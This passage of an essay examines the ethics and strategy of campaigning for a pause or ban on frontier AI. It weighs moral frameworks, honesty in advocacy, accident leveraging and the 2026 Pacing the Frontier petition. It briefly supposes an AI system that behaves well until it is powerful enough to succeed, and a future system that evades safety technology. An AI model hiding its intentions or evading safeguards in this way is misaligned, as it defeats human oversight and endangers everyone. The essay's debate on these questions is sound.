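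Estlund has the stronger argument in this exchange, but other philosophers challenge him on the purpose of principles of justice. If the principles are meant to help real people decide what to do, they have to take account of what those people will do, just as a road engineer allows for drivers who speed. Estlund answers that understanding justice is worthwhile even when it changes nothing in practice, and he points out that most people value higher mathematics and cosmology without asking what they are good for. That is a fair defence of philosophy, but a campaigner with a budget needs principles for choosing between campaigns.

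Estlund refuses to lower the standards of justice to suit people's motives, but he doesn't take the same view of limits on their understanding. *Which Limitations Block Requirements?* denies that there is a principled way to treat the two differently. This matters to anyone who expects governments to botch a pause. Regulators might run one badly because companies had bribed them, which would be wrong, or because they couldn't recognise forbidden research, which may be an excuse. In practice these are hard to separate, since officials who don't want to find violations rarely learn how.

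### Two countries that must stop together

An international halt also requires several governments to act together, and it isn't obvious who has the duty in such cases. Estlund describes a patient who will die unless two surgeons operate. Slice could make the incision and Patch could stitch it up, but each is going golfing whatever the other does. If Slice operated alone, the patient would die in agony. Slice therefore shouldn't operate, and Patch has nothing to stitch, yet it seems clearly wrong that the patient dies.

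Estlund calls the duty here a plural requirement. If Slice cuts, Patch must stitch, and if Patch will stitch, Slice must cut. It also ought to be that both do their part. But the requirement doesn't belong to either surgeon individually, so neither has broken it.

The United States and China may be in the same position. If stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival, neither country has a duty to stop alone, but each must stop if the other does, and they ought to stop together. Hassabis's conditional support for a pause fits this pattern.

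The comparison is incomplete because the surgeons will go golfing whatever happens, whereas presidents can talk to each other before they decide. A government that can't usefully stop alone may still have a duty of its own to find out whether the other government would join it, and it can't use the other's refusal as an excuse if it has never asked.

### Professor Procrastinate

Even if governments have a duty to pause, they might do it badly. Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, published a case with the same structure in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made a version of it famous in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines,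 the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes the comments, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but she won't write them if she agrees to.

Possibilists judge an act by what the person could do afterwards. They think Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Actualists judge it by what she would do afterwards, so they think she ought to decline.

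An advocate faces a similar problem when choosing between a pause that governments would botch and a weaker rule that they would keep. On the invented values used earlier, a well-run pause is worth 100 units and a testing law 10. Suppose a botched pause, in which officials exempt favoured companies and then lift the limits without warning, is worth −10. If governments could run a pause well but would not, a possibilist thinks they ought to adopt the pause, while an actualist thinks they ought to adopt the testing law.

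Nobody can be certain that governments would botch it. If q is the chance that they would run it well, a pause is worth more than a testing law, once adopted, when

100q − 10(1 − q) > 10,

which means when q is above about 18 per cent. An actualist who puts q at 30 per cent should therefore prefer the pause, as a possibilist does. But if a botched pause would be worth −50, q has to be above 40 per cent.

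The main objection to possibilism is that people who follow it can bring about the worst outcome. If the student's life depended on the comments, hardly anyone would want Procrastinate to agree to write them. Possibilists reply that people can have two kinds of duty. On this view, governments have an unconditional duty to pause and do it properly. Given that they won't do it properly, they also have a conditional duty to pass the testing law. Estlund makes a similar distinction, and stresses that the conditional duty arises only because people fail to meet the unconditional one.

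The usual objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. Professor Procrastinate escapes a duty just by being unreliable, and a government could escape the duty to pause by planning to exempt its favourite companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the extreme case of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say he ought to kill one today, although he could easily kill nobody.

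Possibilists can be too lenient as well. Apathetic Andy would give money to charity tomorrow only if he spent this evening reading moral philosophy instead of playing video games. Possibilists let him do either, because he could give the money in both cases. Similarly, a government could in principle run a pause honestly without first creating an independent inspectorate. A possibilist would have to treat the inspectorate as optional, even if the government would give in to lobbying without one.

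Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, thought that Procrastinate ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they argue that he can still do everything he ought. If he said yes and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write it, so the duty to say no would disappear. To hold this view, they had to give up the natural rule that someone who ought to do both of two things ought to do each of them. Travis Timmerman, who defends a compromise called hybridism, instead separates a moral "ought" from a practical "ought" that allows for a person's failings. On his view, people sometimes ought, in the practical sense, to do something wrong now to keep themselves from doing something worse later.

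This dispute matters less to campaigners than to governments. Procrastinate can decide to write the comments, but a friend advising her can't make that decision for her, and a campaigner is in the friend's position. Possibilists agree that the friend should do the best they can, which means advising Procrastinate to decline if she would fail to write them whatever anyone said. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepted that such advice may be false. He compared it to instructing a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. Campaigners have an easier option because they can state both duties, saying that governments ought to pause and do it properly, and that if governments won't, they should at least pass a testing law that they will keep.

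Ministers and chief executives can't treat their own conduct as fixed in the same way. Philosophers called securitists think we should take as given only what we can't now control. A Congress that passes a pause can't stop a later Congress from repealing it, so it has to allow for repeal when it decides. But it can fund the inspectors itself, so its own plan to underfund them is no reason to reject the pause.

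### Welfare and the people who can't wait

How we value outcomes partly determines how bad a botched pause would be and how good a successful one would be. The most familiar method is to maximise expected welfare, which is expected value measured in people's well-being. This method leaves open whether to count people who don't exist yet. If we count them, a small reduction in the risk of extinction usually outweighs a year's delay, but delay matters much more if we count only people alive today.

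Bostrom (2026) takes this approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when he recommends short delays. He thinks superintelligence could reverse ageing as well as cure disease, so he rejects the common comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If safe superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone. Building it now then gives people longer lives on average than never building it if

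(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so they gain as long as x is below about 97 per cent. When Bostrom also allows humanity to wait and build it later, the best delay depends on how fast safety research advances. Very slow progress favours an early launch, because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too, because a short wait is enough.

The 97 per cent figure depends on the enormous gain in life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give 33 per cent. The interests of young and old would also conflict. Someone with ten years left would gain from an immediate launch if the risk were below 67 per cent, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25 per cent. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off shortens the best delay further.

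The formula also ignores how the gains and losses are shared. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the share of humanity expected to die. One reader pointed out that, on this interpretation, we should accept killing 97 per cent of people to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, which most people would find monstrous. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it abhorrent to argue for rushing to superintelligence under present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race threatens his chance of reaching 65.

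### Consent and the worst case

Häggström never agreed to take that risk, and neither did billions of others. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread to write a principle for dealing with uncertain dangers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they wanted the people who might be harmed to take part in an "open, informed and democratic" process. They also thought the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes a dangerous activity. A developer would have to show that a model meets some agreed standard, but not prove with certainty that it is safe.

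Nobody could obtain the consent of every person on Earth, and a rule that required it would also forbid a halt, since patients waiting for a cure haven't agreed to a halt. A workable rule would require that the people at risk have a fair say. The Statement on Superintelligence includes a condition of this kind, under which the prohibition would stay until there was strong public support for lifting it. American polls are weak evidence of consent because Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people at risk.

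Supporters of precaution start from the worst case. Under the maximin rule, we compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too cautious, because we would have to turn down a very likely large gain to avoid a very unlikely small loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

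- we can't estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very unreliably;
- we care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that we can't accept;
- the dangers are realistic.

Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously will probably think frontier AI meets the first, third and fourth conditions. Bostrom would deny that it meets the second, because he thinks the possible gains include centuries of healthy life. A halt also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and it does little to guarantee one if governments can't enforce it.

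In Sven Ove Hansson's example, adding iron acetate to a dying lake might save it but would harm animals on land. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome is to add the chemical and lose the lake anyway, at −17. Maximin therefore recommends doing nothing. Similarly, if a halt to AI development failed, the world would lose the benefits of better AI and suffer the catastrophe as well. A strict follower of maximin would have to reject any halt that might fail in this way.

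Under a different rule, minimax regret, we choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If we add the chemical when we shouldn't have, we are 5 units worse off than we might have been. If we do nothing when the chemical would have saved the lake, we are 7 units worse off, so we should add it. By the same reasoning, a halt that might fail is still worthwhile if the catastrophe it could prevent is bad enough.

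*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to argue that governments should regulate AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. But precautionary rules have serious critics. *There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle and denies that any single rule can capture what it means to be cautious. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends earlier proofs against the principle to cases where nobody can assign probabilities, which its defenders had thought it suited best.

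Advocates should also be clear about why they give the worst case extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from a special concern for bad outcomes that applies even when their probabilities are known. Someone who confidently puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent can justify the extra weight only by the special concern.

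### The four proposals compared

The table applies the four frameworks to the proposals. "For" means better than having no new rule.

| Proposal | Expected welfare | Precaution | Consent | Claims of those who lose by delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | For, if it makes AI much safer and then ends | For, if governments can enforce it | For, if countries outside the coalition also have a say | For a few years at most |
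| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Against, if superintelligence can be made safe | For, if other countries join | Doubtful, since later generations can't agree to it | Strongly against |
| Pause by one country | For, while that country keeps its lead | Against, if a less careful rival takes over | Mixed, since its citizens can vote for it but foreigners can't | Mildly against, since other countries carry on |
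| Mandatory testing | For | For, but too weak on dangers that arise before release | For, if the examiners answer to the public | For, since it delays little |

All four frameworks support mandatory testing over no rule. Bostrom's conclusions fit mandatory testing especially well, since he often finds it best to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Anyone who thinks the main danger comes before release will want something stronger.

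Most of the disagreements in the table come from different beliefs about facts. The case for an international halt depends most on how quickly safety research would lower the risk. The case for a pause by one country depends on whether the next developer would be more reckless, and the case for a permanent ban depends on whether anyone could ever make superintelligence safe. Precaution supports a halt only if inspectors could catch cheating. To judge consent, we would need to know what well-informed people around the world would choose.

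Some disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. By Carlsmith's figures, if waiting a year cut the risk from 20 to 19.5 per cent, it would slightly lower the chance that people alive today survive to see a safe superintelligence, but raise humanity's chance of reaching one. Further research on AI could not settle which of these matters more.

### When an advocate is unsure

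If an advocate who can't decide between the frameworks follows the one that seems most likely to be right, they ignore whatever chance they give to the others. Someone who was 40 per cent confident in expected welfare and 20 per cent confident in each of the others would follow expected welfare, despite thinking there was a 60 per cent chance that one of the others was right.

Advocates could instead score each proposal under every moral framework and average the scores, weighted by their credence in each framework. This needs a common scale, and nobody knows how many years of a patient's life are worth as much as the consent of a million people. A framework that counts trillions of future people could also dominate the average even if advocates gave it very little credence, which raises the same problem as tiny chances of enormous gains.

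A contributor to the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests treating concern for people alive today as one caucus in a "moral parliament". Each moral framework would get seats in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates would bargain. A framework would get no more than its share of seats, even if its calculations involve very large numbers. Delegates who care most about extinction might offer an end date and an exemption for medical AI, and those who represent the sick might accept a halt of a few years in return. A permanent ban would probably fail because too many delegates would object strongly.

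The parliament is only a thought experiment, and two advocates could easily imagine it reaching different bargains. A compromise between moral views can also be a bad policy. For example, a six-month halt is a natural compromise between no halt and a long one, but it could delay cures without making AI much safer if nothing followed it. An advocate therefore has to check what each bargain would do in practice.

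An advocate who is unsure has some reason to prefer measures that governments can reverse. A country that halts for three years and learns that AI is safer than it feared can start again. If it carries on and learns that AI is more dangerous, it may be too late to stop. But delay isn't fully reversible either, because people who die during the wait won't benefit from whatever comes later.

### Describing an ideal outcome

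Some researchers set aside what is likely and ask what institutions people should eventually want. In a 2018 research agenda, the political scientist Allan Dafoe identified this work, called ideal governance, as part of AI governance. A researcher might ask what a company truly committed to safety would write into its constitution, instead of starting with companies' current rules and incentives.

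Critics worry that such plans are dangerous, because people who are sure of their goal may excuse terrible acts in pursuit of it, or force everyone into one way of life. Defenders reply that an ideal can leave people free to live differently, and that planners can revise it as they learn. When Karnofsky polled people about several imagined utopias, one built around personal freedom was much more popular than less liberal ones.

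Other critics say that ideals discourage people by seeming so distant, or that ideals are useless for practical decisions. But different ideals lead to different policies. Someone who wants AI to take over only tedious work has reason to fund systems that assist employees, while someone who wants it to do all work will care more about how people would get an income. Wiens's warning still applies, since a step towards the ideal can leave people worse off. Advocates can use an ideal to decide what to value, but they need evidence about each step before they campaign for it.

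The AI Futures Project published a long-range plan of this sort in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They would delay it until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan may be no more likely to pass than a pause, but a description of what "ready" means would be useful to anyone who proposes a halt, because campaigners who can say only what they want to prevent can't tell when a halt has lasted long enough.

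## Honesty, professional role and permissible tactics

Advocates who know what outcome they want must still decide how openly to ask for it. A policy adviser might think governments should halt frontier training but expect them to refuse, and so ask for mandatory testing instead. This may be a sensible use of her time, but some people who share her fears would call it dishonest.

### Keeping quiet about a halt

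In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, argued that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever their intentions. They were responding to people they kept meeting who wanted progress towards artificial general intelligence to stop but thought it never would. These people avoided outright lies, but they asked only for what seemed feasible and kept their real opinion quiet so that officials would take them seriously.

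Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They wrote that many people in AI safety praised these policies loudly while privately believing that all work on making models more capable should stop. Listeners concluded that hardly any experts wanted a halt, which made things harder for those who openly asked for one. Leahy and Alfour thought people should be honest about something this serious even if they expected honesty to make a catastrophe more likely.

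Several readers objected to this use of "lying," which usually means asserting something the speaker believes is false. One reader gave the example of an activist who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it can pass. She does nothing dishonest unless she conceals her preference elsewhere. Another pointed out that many of the silent people may not want a halt, and worried that Leahy and Alfour's standard would lead people to accuse those who merely disagreed of secret dishonesty.

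Our adviser has several options when she meets a senator:

- She could say that a halt would be a mistake. She believes the opposite, so this is a lie.
- She could call testing the sensible middle course between a halt and doing nothing. The senator will infer that she thinks a halt goes too far, so this is misleading even if she can defend every word.
- She could discuss how to write a testing law and never mention a halt. She is withholding an opinion that nobody asked for.
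- She could say that she would prefer a halt but has come about testing because it can pass this year. She has chosen a priority and said so.

Leahy and Alfour make a good case against the misleading remark about a middle course, but not against an adviser who explains her priority. Whether she may stay silent depends on what the senator can reasonably expect her to say.

A witness at a hearing has less freedom to stay silent. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman of his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman answered on that subject. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. When they asked again, Altman said he feared that "we cause significant harm to the world". That may have been true, but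 a witness whose worst fear is extinction should say so when a senator asks.

Leahy and Alfour had singled out the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for his silence, and he published his views on the day readers were discussing their post. He wrote that a lasting, well-enforced worldwide pause could significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind that aim, but that it had other drawbacks and governments seemed unlikely to adopt it. He had more doubts about a pause in the West alone, and recommended safety requirements that would often slow companies down or temporarily stop them. Lifland similarly ranks an immediate pause first and slow, competitive AI development second. Both men can work for their second choice without misleading anyone about their first.

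There is also a good case for letting negotiators ask for less than they want and say little about it. A coalition could hardly function if every member had to restate its ideal policy at each meeting. Negotiators know that the others keep some preferences private, so nobody relies on an offer as a full account of what the other side believes.

That convention covers demands but not facts. If our adviser tells the senator that the danger is small, to make testing look proportionate, he may trade away the law's outside audits for a minor concession. He would have bargained differently if he had known how large she thought the danger was.

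Advocates can also mislead by demanding more than they want. Starting with a large demand and then conceding may make the other side more generous, but the demand is honest only if the advocate would be glad to see it met. A union that asks for a 10 per cent pay rise and expects five is honest, because it would happily take ten. A campaigner who calls for a permanent ban only to make testing look mild, and who thinks such a ban would be a serious mistake, is not. She also deceives her supporters, who give time and money to a cause she hopes will fail.

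### Does plain speech work?

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that honesty is also the better strategy. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and replied that this could begin within three years.

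Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a statement rather than its tone. In the discussion of his post, he says people who think the danger is large should avoid saying, for example, that everyone can agree terrorists shouldn't get biological weapons, or that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is very small. The second statement concedes something the speaker doesn't believe. But he counts it as courageous when someone building superintelligence says that, ideally, every AI company in the world would be shut down.

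Soares also draws on the failure of California's SB 1047. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion, because he thought politicians had not understood that the bill was about extinction. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had said regulation would put America behind China, and that J.D. Vance had said it would protect established companies from new competitors. He thinks a bill that asks for annual reports to prevent everyone's death looks "fishy".

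This is weak evidence for either side, as Soares acknowledges. Neither Cruz nor Vance decided the fate of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required much more than reports. The later success of the narrower SB 53 fits his friend's view better.

Soares has better evidence from the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. He also reports that few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not do so in public. The results show that blunt claims about extinction need not make serious people stop listening. They are much weaker evidence about votes, since endorsing a book is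 a much smaller commitment than supporting a ban.

One reader of Soares's post warned that treating a disputed claim as obvious annoys people. An adviser who does this can make a senator feel stupid for doubting the claim. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe, and said he did not want anyone to pretend to be certain.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei complains that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in the earlier debate about AI risk. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and helped to polarise the issue. Mowshowitz replies in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei is himself narrowing the range of acceptable actions and attacking people who speak too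 plainly.

Amodei may be right that some demands went beyond the evidence, but that is no reason for people to hide beliefs they can support. Our adviser can tell the senator what she fears, how confident she is, and which of her reasons other experts reject.

### Advocates and honest brokers

How much an expert should volunteer also depends on their job. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for experts, which he illustrates, as American Scientist recounts, with a visitor who asks where to eat. A pure scientist explains what a healthy diet contains, and a science arbiter answers the visitor's questions as a hotel concierge would. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An honest broker describes all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose.

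An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen it. Pielke considers advocacy essential to democracy but objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which experts present their political preferences as if science had settled the matter.

Campaigners are openly issue advocates. PauseAI's goal is clear from its name. It has no duty to make the case for mandatory testing, but it does have a duty not to misstate the evidence against a pause.

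A scientific adviser has a different duty. If a minister asks what the government could do about frontier AI, the adviser should include a halt, with its likely effects, its costs and what it would take to enforce. She can add that she doubts other countries would agree, but the minister is probably a better judge of what Parliament would accept. Pielke thinks an individual can rarely be an honest broker on a contested subject, because everyone has biases and gaps in their knowledge, so he prefers committees. But committees can fail too, and he has accused the United Nations' climate panel of stealth advocacy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology.

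Ethicists often work between these roles. Suppose an ethicist writes a report for legislators that compares transparency rules, testing and liability, but leaves out a pause because she thinks it is unrealistic. Such an omission is usually a political choice, even if she had no political motive. Ethicists have no special skill in predicting votes, and her readers can't check an unstated prediction. The omission also makes the prediction slightly more likely to come true, because legislators seldom adopt proposals that their advisers haven't described.

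No report can cover every idea, and an ethicist whom legislators ask to compare two testing schemes can reasonably ignore a pause in AI development. If her assignment is broader, she can leave a pause out and explain in a sentence or two that she expects governments to refuse one, and what would change her mind. Including a pause isn't neutral either, since listing it suggests that serious people consider it an option.

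Some critics of Pielke doubt that anyone can be neutral enough to act as an honest broker. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan", who admits that all analysis serves some interests more than others but still tries to help people solve a shared problem. An ethicist who favours a halt could act this way by stating her preference and then describing testing as fairly as its supporters would.

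Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and their calls for restraint are more persuasive because they go against their own financial interest. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition was the largest example. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that its signatories included senior executives and that it sought the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. Both people who want to stop today and people who hope never to stop could sign such a petition.

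The petition's wording isn't dishonest, since the request is sincere. But a legislator can't tell from a signature which of these views the signatory holds, so employees who want more than the petition's request should say so when a legislator consults them. They should also say whether they are speaking for themselves or their employer. An engineer who tells a committee that a pause is technically impossible, when he means that his company would lose money, is a stealth advocate in Pielke's sense.

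### How far ahead an ethicist can see

A better reason for an ethicist to leave out a halt might be that nobody can say anything reliable about a world so different from ours. Philosophers discuss this problem in anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify a technology's moral problems early enough to change its design or use. Critics complain that it spreads the industry's hype, distracts from present harms and relies on predictions that usually turn out wrong.

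One defence of anticipatory ethics is that ethicists can avoid most of these faults by staying within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that we can reasonably understand from today's technology and institutions. Within it, they can ask what dangers and opportunities would arise if AI systems gained a particular ability in a society much like ours, without having to predict what will happen. Researchers did this when they warned that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities. The harm so far has been smaller than many feared, partly because those warnings led people to correct or abandon biased systems.

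Looking ahead is most useful when technology is changing quickly, new discoveries soon reach the public, the possible outcomes vary enormously, and people can still influence them. AI fits this description fairly well. The same defence tentatively treats even AI that transforms every part of society as near enough for looking ahead to be useful, because today's companies would probably build it with methods similar to today's.

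If ethicists can say something useful about AI of that kind, they can certainly say something useful about a halt, which would involve chips, inspectors, courts and treaties that already exist in some form. They can ask who would lose their job in the first year, what inspectors could demand to see, and how a company could appeal. They can say much less about a ban in its fiftieth year, because the technology and the governments enforcing the ban might be unrecognisable by then.

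The horizon keeps society roughly as it is, so an ethicist who applies it strictly to unlikely proposals may treat current political opposition as permanent, even though several company leaders changed their positions within six months of 2026. She would do better to keep the institutions fixed and let the politics vary, by asking what a halt would do if governments agreed to one.

### Waiting for an accident

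Some advocates expect argument alone to fail and look for an event that will force governments to act. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne consider how humanity might come to ban research into dangerous AI. One route is through accidents that frighten governments while there is still time to respond. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near miss to push for a ban.

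Cappelen and his co-authors illustrate the idea with an AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is hurt, nobody intervenes and companies carry on. In 2040 a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing the 2030 disaster removed a warning that might have saved everyone. They don't conclude that engineers should let every accident happen, because accidents do harm and many would do little to bring about a ban.

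An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and engineers can't promise a simple fix. The three philosophers think the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that accidents at nuclear plants made new reactors much harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no government has banned them.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that this strategy is either permissible or effective. It would make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they had already fixed, and a very large one might come too late. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous AI system could behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed.

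In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally important sense. Everyone "allows" accidents if that means doing less than everything possible to prevent them. The three reserve the word for cases such as those where we would ordinarily expect someone to help, and that person knows they could have prevented the harm.

This justifies preparing for accidents that other people cause. A campaigner who keeps a draft bill ready for a policy window has harmed nobody. Campaigners who cited the July 2026 hacking incident as a reason to slow down also did nothing wrong, provided they described it accurately.

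The defence is less convincing for another part of the proposal. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. There are respectable arguments for liability, but accepting this one involves treating the victims as a means of persuading everyone else. By the same reasoning, the effectiveness of mandatory testing would count against it. A safety engineer who put in less effort for this reason would be allowing harm even in the three philosophers' narrow sense, since preventing accidents is the engineer's job.

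*AI Survival Stories* also mentions fake accidents as a possible route to a ban, without recommending them. Staging one would be a lie by any definition, and if anyone exposed it, the public would have good reason to doubt the next real warning.

### Anger over lost jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on unemployment than on accidents to build support for a ban on frontier research. If AI replaced workers very quickly, they argue, unions around the world could demand a ban and would have enough members to get it. Companies would find it harder to dismiss mass redundancies as a technical fault. Small businesses and other employers might join in if automation threatened them too.

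This works only if the anger is widespread and sudden. If jobs disappear gradually, people find new ones, governments offer small concessions, and workers blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They therefore suggest that advocates might support faster automation for now and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on using AI and a universal basic income.

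They admit that this is ethically dubious but think it is better than exploiting accidents. Society generally lets companies replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, largely because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run.

That comparison leaves out what the advocate is trying to achieve. An employer who replaces a worker with a machine has no reason to mind if the worker finds a better job the next day. Under Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy, the advocate needs that worker to stay unemployed and angry. The advocate also hopes for an eventual ban on more advanced AI, which would prevent much of the prosperity that was supposed to justify the harm. Opposing income support is even harder to defend, because it makes people poorer purely for political effect.

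The strategy also looks poor when judged by its likely consequences. The harm to workers would be large and fairly certain, but the benefit depends on their anger producing a ban that works. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, worsen international tensions and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, but that is a very small victory. A ban won by European workers might have no effect on China or the United States. The more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI becomes to remove, so rapid automation could make a ban less likely.

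Sterri and Skjelbred reply to another worry, that AI could become dangerous before it replaces many workers. They expect investors to demand profitable products during development, so job losses should come first. That may be true of investment as a whole, but a company can use a new model for its own research before the model has replaced any workers outside the company.

### Could they say it in public?

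In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed a test for plans of this kind. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only while its principle stays secret. The test allows some secrets. A tax office can announce that it makes surprise inspections without publishing the dates, and a negotiator can keep her final offer private because everyone knows that negotiators do so.

Preparing for an accident easily passes the test of whether a tactic would still work if disclosed. MIRI can say publicly that it has drafted a treaty in case a disaster changes governments' minds, and saying so may even make the draft more useful. An adviser who asks for testing while openly preferring a halt also passes. Demanding a ban only as a bluff fails, because legislators have little reason to make concessions once they know it is a bluff.

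The plan to exploit automation fares worst. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that campaigners could hardly lead workers against AI after doing nothing to protect their jobs. They therefore imagine some advocates speeding up automation while others form alliances with unions. They leave open whether anyone could organise this secretly. If the public found out, the plan would fail.

Separating the two groups would make the deception worse. The alliance builders would ask unions to trust them while knowing that their partners had helped put union members out of work. If the unions found out, they would have good reason to avoid everyone who campaigns about AI risk, including those who had no part in the plan.

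Advocates can make honest use of public concern about jobs. A campaigner who fears that AI will cause human extinction can work with a union that fears redundancies if she tells its members what she wants and why. She should also support help for people who lose their jobs, even if that help makes them less angry and a halt to AI development less likely.

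## How to redesign an unlikely proposal

A campaigner who openly calls for a halt to AI development may find that no senator will vote for one. She can then change the proposal so that her campaign achieves something even if governments never halt development, or halt it only years later. She could ask them to prepare for a halt without starting one, to pass a law that takes effect only under stated conditions, or to begin with a step they can reverse.

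### The means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a petition published by employees of rival AI companies on 28 July 2026, asks only for preparation. It warns that automated AI research could push progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

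The petition had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A count reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough because the company sizes came from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the petition. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised his rivals' talk of "doom" on the day Meta's chief scientist signed.

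Mowshowitz credits the wording for this support. The drafters distinguished preparing to intervene from intervening, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another promised to fight so that "we don't pause forever".

Washington's response was mixed. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios. But the Trump administration had argued that international rules would handicap the United States against China. The Next Web thought this position might be softening as models began to find real security flaws. Representative Ted Lieu linked the petition to his proposed "kill-switch" bill. By September, Vice President JD Vance was saying that AI companies were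 "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). China dismissed pacing as a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*).

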